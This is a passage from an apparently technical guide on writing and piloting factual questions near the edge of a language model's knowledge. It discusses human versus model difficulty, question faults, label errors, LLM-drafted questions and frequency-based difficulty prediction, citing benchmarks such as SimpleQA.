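*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) gives some idea of how fast models improve. It tests them on Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word. For instance, a football coach, an egg liqueur and a legal profession give *advocaat*. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, solved 59.2% of the 200 test puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, solved 88.8%, so the odds of a right answer rose by a factor of about 5.5. If the odds rose by that factor on every puzzle, Sol would solve 85% of the time a puzzle that GPT-4.1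 solved half the time, which would put it outside the boundary band after 15 months. Much of the gain came from thinking, because Sol solved only 69.9% with thinking switched off. Searching through candidate words helps with these puzzles, so knowledge of single facts may have grown more slowly.

People also generalise too readily from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people revise their expectations about one question after seeing the answer to another. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them on the wrong questions. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics,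 and estimated how well another person or an AI system would do. They expected the AI to do better than other people and to vary less from topic to topic. A writer with these expectations would not expect a model to know one fact and miss a related one.

### Famous subjects and exact details

Fame can mislead a writer in the other direction. "On what date did Albert Einstein start work at the Swiss patent office?" looks easy because every model knows Einstein. But the answer, 23 June 1902, appears in far fewer texts than his name does, and a week earlier the Swiss authorities had appointed him, which gives the model a plausible wrong date. The same model might name the designer of an obscure monument without trouble, if nearly every text about the monument mentions the designer. Difficulty belongs to the particular fact, and the fame of the person or thing is only a rough guide to it. (How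 often a subject appears in text is still useful for predicting difficulty, as a later section explains.)

Some evidence suggests that models do worse on questions whose answers are numbers. Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, gave models 3,968 questions from a Japanese quiz app that records how many players answer correctly. Sarashina2, a Japanese model, got 91.8% right overall but 83.7% when the answer was a number. For GPT-4o the figures were 95.0% and 92.2%. Human players' accuracy fell only from 41.6% to 39.7%.

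This doesn't quite show that exact dates are hard, because many of the numerical questions required counting. One asked how many US states have a coastline. The quiz's answer is 24, but the usual count of states on the ocean or the Gulf of Mexico is 23, so a model can also be marked wrong for a correct answer.

### Answers a model can guess

A model that had never read about the composer Einojuhani Rautavaara could still answer from his name that he was born in Finland, though the question may look hard because most people haven't heard of him. Knowing the period of an event can also be enough. A model can name the British prime minister when the Humber Bridge opened if it places the opening in the 1980s, because Margaret Thatcher held office throughout that decade. Common patterns help as well. "On what date did Eyvind Johnson receive the Nobel Prize in Literature?" seems to require recalling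 an exact date, but a model only has to recall the year, 1974, because the ceremony takes place on 10 December every year.

If a model knows an answer with probability *k* and otherwise guesses correctly with probability *g*, its success rate is *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. A model that doesn't know the answer but has a 60% chance of guessing it therefore has a success rate of 0.6, which makes the question look like a good boundary question. The question can still test whether the model's confidence is calibrated, but that confidence is in a guess rather than a memory.

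A model can make the same guess on every run. Suppose an evaluator asks for the country of birth of 20 obscure people with Finnish names, 17 of whom were born in Finland. A model that knows none of these people may answer "Finland" every time. It will be right on every run for 17 questions and wrong on every run for the other three, which looks like firm knowledge with a few stable errors. The appropriate confidence in each answer is 85%.

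Writers find it hard to tell how much a question gives away. Van Noord and Voors removed puzzles that clearly needed only one or two of their three clues, but GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 63.2% of the remaining puzzles from two clues and 10.3% from one. In the Japanese quiz, GPT-4o answered 44.2% of the questions correctly from the first quarter of the text. Some of those openings must have contained enough to identify the answer, so not all of the correct answers were guesses. The share fell to 18.4% when the answer was a number, which fits the idea that numbers are harder to guess than names.

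### How weakly human measures predict model errors

Each of these mistakes matters only if people and models find different questions hard. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest comparison. It estimates difficulty from the pattern of models' right and wrong answers, using existing results from a public leaderboard for between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six main question collections.

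The researchers used the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory. It gives each language model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *β*, and sets the chance of a right answer at 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*)). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers at once. The order of difficulty hardly changed when the researchers used only a quarter of the models. Two newer models left out of the estimates also did worse on the questions rated harder.

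Kordi and colleagues then compared these difficulties with common measures: question and answer length, number of reasoning steps, school grade, expert ratings from 1 to 3, and two scales of the thinking a question demands. The table gives the rank correlations that the researchers highlight. A value of 1 means both measures put the questions in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

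| Collection | Human measure | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | Answer length | −0.13 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Answer length | −0.14 |
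| GPQA-Extended (graduate science) | Answer length | −0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro (examination questions) | Answer length | −0.28 |

On ARC, a set of school science questions and the only set with expert ratings, every measure had a weak positive correlation. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The answer is that it speeds up, but both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong, and the question ranks among the hardest tenth for models. An eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams ranks among the easiest tenth.

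The study's appendix describes answer length as consistently negatively correlated with difficulty, which contradicts the 0.56 for MATH. The MATH questions all come from the hardest of that collection's five levels, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. More importantly, most of the human measures, such as question length, only indirectly reflect how hard people find a question. A school grade mainly records when pupils learn the topic. The study is strong evidence against using such measures to predict difficulty for models, but weaker evidence about how often people and models fail on the same questions.

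Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a similar figure for mathematics in *RIDE*. They gave 2,000 hard problems to 35 models, estimated difficulty with the Rasch model, and found a rank correlation of 0.34 between these estimates and what they call human-rated difficulty. People designed the rating scale for mathematics competitions, but researchers also use language models to apply it, so some of the "human" ratings may not come from people.

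Neither study gives much evidence about factual recall. In a word problem, every extra step is another chance to go wrong, which may explain why the number of steps predicts errors on GSM8K, but a factual question like "Who designed this theatre?" has no steps to count. The weak correlations on reasoning tasks are therefore a reason to distrust human labels on probes too, but they don't measure how wrong those labels are.

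### Tests on factual questions

The Japanese quiz is a more direct test because it has success rates from real players. Overall, human and model error rates rose together. But in half of the settings that Sugiura and colleagues tried, the models made the most errors on questions that only 20% to 40% of players got wrong. One of the easier questions asked for a portable light used for camping, whose name comes from the Ancient Greek word for "torch". Two thirds of players correctly answered "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch", apparently because that word was in the question.

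The study also found that whether an answer had its own Wikipedia article mattered to models but hardly at all to people. GPT-4o's error rate was 3.4% for answers with an article and 12.7% for those without, while players were right 41.9% and 40.5% of the time, respectively. A writer who relies on a sense of what people know has no reason to notice this difference. The overall scores of GPT-4o and the players aren't comparable, though, because players compete to answer before the question has finished and their skill level is unknown.

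In the trivia study by Mosolova and Seddah, difficulty labels written for people somewhat predicted how accurately models answered. On 8,640 questions in French, the 30 models averaged 60% on beginner questions, 52% on intermediate ones and 48% on expert ones. Blind guessing gives 25%, so if the models guess evenly among the options when they don't know the answer, they knew about 47%, 36% and 31% of the answers.

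But a question's topic could matter more than its difficulty label. Ministral-8B scored 27 points lower on music than on history, more than twice the average drop from beginner to expert questions. The researchers also gave five French speakers the questions on the six topics where models scored highest and the six where they scored lowest. On the lowest-scoring topics, people did gradually worse from beginner to expert level, while the models stayed close to 25% at every level. If that holds up, questions on a topic the model doesn't know will fall outside the boundary band even if they are labelled "beginner". This is only a first indication, because just five people took part and the hardest topics were chosen because models had failed on them.

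*Do great minds think alike?* (2024) compared people and AI systems on quizbowl, a trivia game whose questions start with obscure clues and end with a giveaway. The AI systems tended to do better on questions that asked for a specific fact, while people did better when they had to work out the answer from indirect clues. Rewriting a direct question as a riddle might therefore make it harder for a model even if the fact is no rarer, but the question would then test more than recall.

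### When people and models find the same questions hard

On some tasks, human difficulty is a fair guide to model difficulty. Van Noord and Voors collected three human answers to each of their Dutch puzzles and grouped the puzzles by how many of the three were right. The table shows the percentage each model solved in each group.

| Model | No human answer right (43 puzzles) | One (47) | Two (53) | All three (57) |
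|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 45.4 | 62.6 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.5 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 95.3 |

Models and people may have agreed because both found puzzles easier when the answers were common words. The rank correlation between word frequency and success was 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people. The researchers had also removed puzzles with obscure clues, which would exclude many of the cases, like the Auroville sphere, where training on a wide range of text gives a model an advantage over people.

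Human difficulty was also a less useful guide to the strongest model's performance. GPT-4o's scores span 46 points across the four groups, but Sol's scores on the last three groups differ by only five. If an evaluator kept only the 43 puzzles that none of the three people solved, Sol would still be right nearly three times in four. Its success rate on many of those puzzles might be close to 1.

A writer has to predict errors on single questions, and rated difficulty predicts those less well than group averages suggest. In the RIDE study, the correlation between rated difficulty and errors was 0.34 across individual questions, and 0.52 when the researchers compared average accuracy at each level of difficulty.

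In an earlier study, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested several families of models on tasks from addition to geographical knowledge. They also found that models made fewer errors on questions that people consider easy, but still made some errors at every level of difficulty. The newer models in each family less often declined to answer and gave more wrong answers instead. Those models are now several generations old, and Sol's scores show how much error rates have changed since. But the later quiz studies still found questions that are easy for people and hard for models.

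A writer can use how hard people find each question to sort a large pool roughly, especially when the target model is weak and the questions concern common knowledge. But the writer can't tell from this which questions lie at the edge of what the model knows.

### Language models as question writers and raters

Evaluators increasingly ask language models to write questions and label their difficulty. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well 21 models estimate how hard questions are for people. They used questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and both parts of the SAT, an American college admission test, all with difficulty levels from real students. Each model received a question with its correct answer and estimated how hard students would find the question.

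The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the students' results. The correlation reached 0.41 on SAT mathematics but only 0.13 on the medical questions, which depend most on factual knowledge. Stronger models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, while GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44. The models agreed with each other more than with the students, so averaging several ratings wouldn't cancel out all of their errors.

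Part of the reason may be that so little of the material was hard for the models. Among the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. When Li, Chen and colleagues told models to answer as a weak student would, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. The researchers call this a curse of knowledge, by analogy with the human one.

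The researchers also checked whether models gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions they themselves got wrong. The average AUROC was 0.56, barely better than chance, and GPT-5 did best at 0.67. The researchers conclude that models can't foresee their own errors, but the models were rating difficulty for students, with the answer in front of them. A model could correctly rate a question as easy for students and still get it wrong. The result shows that such ratings don't help find the boundary of a model's own knowledge, but not whether a model could predict its errors if asked directly about its own chances.

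Newer models may be worse at judging what people find hard. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had models label 1,443 reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.1's best score was 0.578, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. ConvBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on labelled examples, scored 0.625. GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty and did very poorly on the hard questions.

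*The "Easy Trap"* (La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues, 2026) shows that difficulty ratings can be wrong for individual questions even when the overall order is reasonable. Four AI systems rated 32 arithmetic questions that 770 Indonesian undergraduates had answered, and the rank correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. But the systems gave 100 ÷ ½ an average difficulty of 12 out of 100, and only 34% of the students got it right. The calculation takes one step, but it is tempting to halve the number, and 50 was a common wrong answer. Stable errors may be hard to predict for a similar reason, since a writer can't tell from a question about Obama's birthplace that a model may associate him with Chicago.

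All three studies test models that judge difficulty for people. An evaluator who needs boundary questions wants to know what is hard for a model, and these results don't show how well a model could predict that. They do show a risk in asking a model for "hard trivia questions". "Hard" could mean hard for people or hard for models, and a model that takes it to mean people may supply facts that are obscure to people but familiar to most models. Asking a second model to confirm that the questions are hard helps little if both make the same misjudgements.

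When a model writes questions from memory, it can only supply a correct answer if it recalls the fact, so the questions with correct answers will lean towards what it already knows. If the target model is the same model or a close relative, it will easily answer many of them, even those labelled difficult.

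## Writing candidate questions

Writers can't reliably guess where a model's knowledge ends, so they need a pool of questions with a wide enough range of difficulty to include that boundary. A later trial run on the model, the pilot, shows which questions fall in the band. To build the pool, the writer picks facts from a source and turns each one into a short series of questions that should get steadily harder.

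Working from a source lets the writer ask about facts they don't already know. Ideally, the target model was probably trained on that source, so that a wrong answer is more likely to reflect weak memory than a fact missing from its training data. *FACTS Parametric*, the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), requires a Wikipedia page that supports each answer, because most models train on Wikipedia. It also draws on the least common of the topics that many users ask about, because the popular ones tend to be too easy.

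### A series of five questions

In a graded series, one feature changes at a time. The writer can keep the subject and ask for finer detail, or keep the question and move to lesser-known subjects. The series below asks for increasingly fine detail about Tipacoque, a small municipality in Colombia. The answers come from an entry in *SimpleQA Verified*.

| Question | Answer | Expected effect of the step |
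|---|---|---|
| In which country is the municipality of Tipacoque? | Colombia | Starting point; the name suggests Latin America, so a guess may succeed |
| In which department of Colombia is the municipality of Tipacoque? | Boyacá | A guess has to pick out one of 32 departments |
| In which year was the municipality of Tipacoque, Boyacá, Colombia, created? | 1968 | Many more plausible answers, and probably fewer texts that state the fact |
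| In which month and year was it created? | November 1968 | A model that knows only the year has to guess among 12 months |
| On what day, month and year was it created? | 28 November 1968 | A model that knows only the month has to guess among 30 days |

In the actual test, the last two questions would repeat the full name. The step from department to year is the least clean because it changes both the kind of fact and the level of detail.

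The three date questions are nested, since anyone who knows the exact date also knows the year. Suppose the model gives the right year on 60% of runs. If its month and day are random guesses, its success rate drops to 5% on the fourth question and below 0.2% on the fifth, so only the third is a boundary question. If it has learned the date as a whole, its success rate stays near 60% on all three. A series may therefore contain several boundary questions or none, so the writer needs many series on different subjects.

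A series on less known subjects could start with the question of when Turbo, a Colombian port, was founded (1840), followed by the same question about the small town of Motavita (1816). Both questions come from SimpleQA. Adding Tipacoque would be a mistake because it would change the meaning of the question as well as the subject. Its question is about when the municipality was "created", and a settlement can exist long before it becomes a municipality.

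Templates keep the wording constant, but they also repeat any mistake. *PolyFact* (2026), a study of factual recall in 12 languages, found that one template had replaced "country" with "municipality" in 784 Arabic questions about citizenship.

### How faulty questions imitate difficulty

A faulty question can produce a low or intermediate success rate even when the model knows the fact. Five requirements help prevent this.

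**A candidate question needs one indisputable answer.** While checking SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. If the answer key lists only 2014, a model that knows both years and names each half the time has a success rate of 0.5, so this looks like an ideal boundary question even though both of the model's answers are correct.

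A question with several right answers also distorts a model's confidence if the evaluator measures confidence by agreement between runs. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of a model that is right on 18 of 20 runs. If the question has one right answer, agreement gives a confidence of 0.9. If six of the runs name acetaminophen and twelve name ibuprofen, both of which relieve headaches, the confidence in acetaminophen is only 0.3. The researchers also varied the number of right answers to questions written from shared templates, such as naming someone who won a certain award between two given years. When the number of right answers went from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48% to 62%, but its agreement-based confidence fell from 51% to 36%. Its stated confidence fell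 only from 95% to 92%.

*IRB* (2026) automates part of this check by asking a language model whether a question has one possible answer or several. A question asking for a book by a named author on a specific topic in a given year counts as having one answer, while one asking for a film that premiered at Cannes in 2023 counts as having several.

**The answer should not change over time.** Otherwise, a model with older training data may keep giving an answer that used to be right, which looks like a stable error. SimpleQA's writers, for instance, had to ask who Meredith's partner is in season 13 of *Grey's Anatomy*, not just who her partner is. They weren't allowed to just add "as of 2023", because that would make the questions sound contrived. One published example from FACTS Parametric breaks this rule. The question is "cristian mijares record", and the answer gives the boxer's wins, losses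 and draws, which is only right until his next fight.

**Stated precision.** A question that asks "when" leaves the model to choose between a year and a date, so SimpleQA's writers had to specify which they wanted. Numbers need a tolerance. For a question on how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, SimpleQA's reference answer was 8,282, and its grader rejected 8,333. *SimpleQA Verified* accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. It generally requires an exact match for counts up to 50 and allows about 1% either way up to 10,000 and about 5% above that. Stating these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

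**A question should not depend on one source.** Two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. If the answer key uses one date and the model learned the other, the model will appear to be consistently wrong. SimpleQA required support from at least two different websites. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart, asks for two to four sources per question and rules out unverified community wikis. A question's wording can also depend on a source, if it makes sense only to someone with the page open.

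**A low chance of guessing correctly.** Lucky guesses can put a question in the boundary band even if the model doesn't know the answer. A useful test from *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of mathematics problems, is that a reader who makes several guesses without working anything out should have no realistic chance of success. FACTS Parametric excludes yes/no questions for the same reason.

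### How SimpleQA checked its answers

A paid annotator wrote each SimpleQA question and its answer, and linked to a supporting page. The annotator also had to find at least one of four model answers wrong, a rule that affects measured calibration. Automatic classifiers sent questions back for revision if they had missing units, more than one answer or an answer that could change. A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer. The question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched and the second annotator judged that the answer was indisputable and wouldn't change.

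Finally, a third annotator answered 1,000 questions from the finished set, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues examined all 56 and found that the grader was mistaken in 15 cases, the annotator had answered incompletely in seven, and the annotator had contradicted the source they cited in six. The other 28 were due to faults in the questions or answers, so the researchers estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between about 2% and 4%.

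This method can't catch a mistake that all three annotators copy from the same web page, so the true figure may be higher. When Google DeepMind researchers compared sources for *SimpleQA Verified*, they dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) because of ambiguity or conflicting answers. This rate can't be applied to all of SimpleQA, because the researchers had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and those are more often faulty.

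Even their cleaned set contains errors. One of its published examples asks for the latitude of Lilongwe, Malawi, and gives the city's longitude, 33.7738, as the answer. The latitude is about 14 degrees south. A model that knows this will be marked wrong on every run, probably despite high confidence in its answer.

Draft questions contain many more faults than those in finished sets. For *ListQA* (2026), whose answers are lists of three to ten items, reviewers found no problem in 39% of about 10,000 draft questions, fixed 51% and discarded 10%. An evaluator should therefore plan for a second person to answer every question independently.

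### Why label errors weigh more as models improve

Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions are faulty and the grader marks the model wrong on all of them. As the model improves, it makes fewer real errors, but the number of false errors stays at 30.

| Model's error rate on sound questions | Real errors | False errors | False share of all recorded errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 582 | 30 | 5% |
| 20% | 194 | 30 | 13% |
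| 5% | 49 | 30 | 38% |
| 1% | 10 | 30 | 76% |

The same holds within one test for answers at different levels of confidence. If faults are spread evenly, a perfectly calibrated model is marked right on 48.5% of the answers it gives at 50% confidence, only 1.5 points too low. At 99% confidence it is marked right on 96% of answers, so it seems to make four times as many errors as it really does. Label errors therefore distort results most on easy questions and in studies of confident mistakes.

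In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found this pattern when they rechecked parts of 15 older benchmarks, including mathematics, logic and reading tests, on which models already scored highly. In most of these benchmarks, faulty questions or labels accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

To find the faults, the researchers gave each question to several models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. An evaluator can do the same with a pool of probes, but the method misses faulty questions on which all the models agree with the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this method to flag suspicious labels. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. They also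 traced some errors to older datasets whose labels later benchmarks had copied, so published questions need checking too.

### Drafting questions with an agent

Language models can do much of the drafting. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a closed-book test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. An agent running on GPT-5 drafts the questions from authoritative, up-to-date sources. It then filters them for similarity, difficulty and ambiguity, and revises or discards those that fail, while people review the results. Each question must be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer, and must not depend on a particular source. It must also have a single answer that is short, exact and in a stated format.

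One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so the agent changed it to "Which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Another draft asked what error is thrown "in the example of super.prop", which makes sense only to someone looking at that documentation page. The agent revised it to ask which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop. It discarded a question about the date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of the source rather than the subject.

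The revisions make the questions clearer, but they can also change their difficulty. In the legal question, the court and year give a model more clues. The JavaScript question is now self-contained, but the language has only a few built-in error types, so a model that doesn't know the answer has a fair chance of guessing it. A writer who revises a question should measure its difficulty again.

Because the agent works from sources, its questions aren't limited to what GPT-5 can recall, but Jackson and colleagues warn that the wording may still favour models from the GPT-5 family. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors and removed those that had become too easy, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

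### Knowledge Boundary Discovery

Knowledge Boundary Discovery, which Wang and Lu presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses a model's answers to decide what to ask next, whereas AA-Omniscience's agent starts from documents. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A language model with 9 billion parameters writes the questions for three target models, which have 6 or 7 billion parameters each.

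Each round has four steps:

1. The agent chooses a question on a given topic. Usually it takes the one with the highest expected reward, but sometimes it picks at random to explore.
2. The target model answers, and the agent calculates the entropy of the response, *E* = −Σ *P*(*w*) log *P*(*w*), where *P*(*w*) is the probability of word *w*. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one word and high when it spreads it over many.
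3. The agent receives a reward of |*E*ₚᵣₑᵥ − *E*|, the size of the change in entropy since the previous response, and updates its estimate of how valuable such questions are.
4. The agent updates its belief about whether the question is within the model's knowledge. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−*β*(*E*ₜₕ − *E*))), where *E*ₜₕ is a threshold and *β* sets how sharply belief changes around it. With a threshold of 40 and *β* at 0.1, an entropy of 27 gives a probability of 0.79, and an entropy of 206 gives practically 0.

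The round repeats until the entropy falls below a threshold or the agent reaches a maximum number of steps. Wang and Lu count questions with an entropy of 40 or less as within the model's knowledge and those with 170 or more as beyond it. About 20% of more than 2,000 responses fell in between.

These scores probably reflect the length of the answer as well as the model's knowledge. With a vocabulary of 65,000 words, the entropy of a single word choice can't exceed 16 bits, or about 11 nats. A score of 206 in either unit must therefore be a sum over many words, and a long answer can reach it even if the model is only modestly uncertain about each word. Wang and Lu's examples fit this explanation. "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" scored 27, while "What challenges might future telemedicine face?" scored 206. The telemedicine question has no single right answer, so it can't test whether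 the model knows a fact. The treaty question is also faulty, because Russia and Persia fought several wars.

The reward also does little to keep the agent near the boundary. Moving from an entropy of 200 to 30 earns 170 points, while asking two questions in a row with an entropy of 100 earns nothing. To find boundary questions, an agent would need a reward that peaks at intermediate values of the success rate *p*, such as *p*(1 − *p*), and several runs per question to estimate *p*.

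Wang and Lu compared their questions with KUQ, a human-made set of answerable questions and questions with no known answer. They measured how well the target models' expressions of uncertainty matched the labels in each set. For the Llama model, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.725 on the generated questions and 0.732 on KUQ. The other two models also scored similarly on both sets.

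This shows that the models hedge about equally well on the two sets. It doesn't show that the generated questions lie at the edge of a model's knowledge, because a mixture of easy trivia and unanswerable questions could produce the same scores. It also doesn't show that the model answers the "within" questions correctly, because low entropy means only that the model is confident, and a wrong answer it gives consistently would count as knowledge.

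In another comparison, human experts wrote questions in response to the model's answers. Both the experts and the agent brought entropy below 40, and the experts did so faster. Random questions from a popular science book didn't bring it that low within 50 rounds. But this comparison tests how well each method finds questions the model answers confidently, and those are mostly clear-cut.

### Repetition and balance

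SimpleQA contains 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded or created, which make up 2.7% of the set. *SimpleQA Verified* reports this cluster and smaller ones on Indian vehicle registration codes and *South Park* episodes, and suggests that annotators may have had an incentive to write many similar questions. Keeping only one question per source document removed 28.5% of SimpleQA, and removing questions with similar meanings or words brought the total removed to 38.4%.

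Near-duplicate questions provide less information than the same number of independent questions, because a model that fails on one is likely to fail on the others. If the outcomes of *n* questions have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.3, the 119 Colombian questions are equivalent to only about 3.3. That is too few to check calibration at one confidence level, and the answers mostly show how the model handles a single kind of fact.

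Duplicate questions don't necessarily change the average score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1% on the full set and 54.4% after the researchers removed duplicates, although they also favoured harder questions when choosing which to keep. Duplicates have a larger effect on how certain an evaluator can be about the result.

Graded series create the same problem by design. If the five questions in a series have an average correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 1.7 independent questions, so 100 series (500 questions) provide about as much as 167. The whole series is useful for locating the boundary, but for measuring calibration it is safer to keep one question per series and write more series.

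The mix of topics and answer types also affects a model's measured accuracy. In SimpleQA, 33% of the answers are dates. *SimpleQA Verified* reduced this to 22%, with 20% people, 19% numbers and 15% places. If a model is 20 points less accurate on dates than on other answers, that change alone raises its overall accuracy by about two points. An evaluator should therefore set quotas for topics and answer types before writing, and apply them again after the pilot, because discarding questions outside the boundary band may remove far more from some categories than from others.

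## Estimating difficulty before the model is asked

Running thousands of candidate questions many times each on the target model takes a lot of compute, and much of it goes to questions outside the boundary band. An evaluator can reduce this by estimating difficulty first and piloting only the candidates likely to fall within the band. Some predictors need only a public count of how well known a subject is. Others need a helper model, access to the target model's internals, or a record of how many other models answered.

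### How often a fact appears in the training text

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters slightly after each batch of training text. A fact that appears in thousands of passages affects the parameters thousands of times, while a fact that appears in only one may barely change them. The number of times a fact appears in the training text should therefore predict how likely the model is to recall it.

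Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested this on OLMo-7B, one of the few models whose training text is public. They asked it for 1,197 facts, such as the capitals of countries, in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a right answer.

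That figure almost certainly describes groups of facts. The researchers scored each answer as right or wrong, so a probability of recall must be the share of right answers among facts with similar counts. A question writer needs to predict how single facts differ, and averaging within groups hides most of that variation.

The same study also tried to predict whether the model knew individual facts, using the cut-off in document counts that best separated known facts from unknown ones. For English, the cut-off was 108 documents. The researchers tested it on the 914 English facts left after removing those written identically in another language. The cut-off gave the right prediction for 751 of them, while assuming that the model knew every fact would have been right for 747. The model got 167 facts wrong, and the cut-off correctly predicted only 11 of these errors.

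This was a hard test of frequency as a predictor, because only 18 of the 914 facts fell below the cut-off. A set with more obscure facts would give it more chances to identify difficult questions. Still, the model got 17% of the facts above the cut-off wrong, so a high count doesn't guarantee recall.

One reason may be that a document can mention both names without stating the fact. The count also leaves out competing answers, such as Chicago for Obama's birthplace.

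Low counts can mislead too. In Arabic, 209 of the model's 210 right answers were for facts with counts below the Arabic cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. Evaluators testing a model in a less widely used language should therefore also count how often the fact appears in English.

### Popularity as a substitute for frequency

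Most developers don't publish their training text, so evaluators often estimate a question's difficulty from the popularity of its subject. An early example is PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from templates, which Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and found that the models of the time did much worse on less popular subjects. Larger models improved mainly on the popular ones.

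Another common measure is the number of entries about a subject in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) compares these counts with how often the same names occur in OLMo's training text. The correlation between the logarithms of the two counts was 0.29, so one explains less than a tenth of the variation in the other. Some of the mismatch may arise because a search for a name also finds other people and places that share it, but Wikidata counts are still a weak proxy for training frequency.

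Even accurate counts for each name don't fully capture difficulty, which can also depend on the order of the names in the question. The same researchers asked OLMo2-32B to confirm marriages between a person whose name appears at least 100,000 times and one whose name appears at most 1,000 times. The model confirmed 71% of them when the question put the famous person first ("Is A married to B?") and 45% when the order was reversed. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference. These were yes/no questions, so the gap may be different when a model has to produce a name. A writer should still treat "Who is A's husband?" and "Who is B's wife?" as separate questions whose relative difficulty is unknown.

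Popularity also affects some models more than others. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked three models to list everything they knew about 600 subjects, 200 in each of three popularity bands. The researchers checked the lists against Wikipedia and other web pages. The table shows the share of reference facts that each model mentioned and the share of its statements that the sources supported.

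| Model | Facts mentioned: least popular | Middle | Most popular | Statements supported: least popular | Middle | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 34% | 47% | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 37% | 47% | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9% | 9% | 9% | 46% | 43% | 43% |

DeepSeek's statements became more reliable as subjects became more popular, while GPT-5.4's became less reliable and Llama's hardly changed. The study measured popularity by Wikidata entries, which may have blurred the differences. It also measured what models mention on their own, which isn't the same as what they can recall when asked. Still, the results are a reason to check a popularity cut-off from one model before using it on another.

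### What facts seen only once can predict

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a minimum error rate for a type of fact from the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The argument applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from anything else it knows.

This estimate uses a statistical result by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose the training text contains *N* statements of birthdays, and each statement has probability *q* of being about a particular person. The probability that this person's birthday appears exactly once is *Nq*(1 − *q*)^(*N* − 1). Adding this up over all people and dividing by *N* gives the expected share of statements whose birthday appears only once, Σ *q*(1 − *q*)^(*N* − 1). The probability that the next statement is about someone whose birthday never appeared is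 Σ *q*(1 − *q*)^*N*. The two sums are nearly equal when each *q* is small, so the share of birthdays stated only once estimates how often new questions will concern facts the model has never seen.

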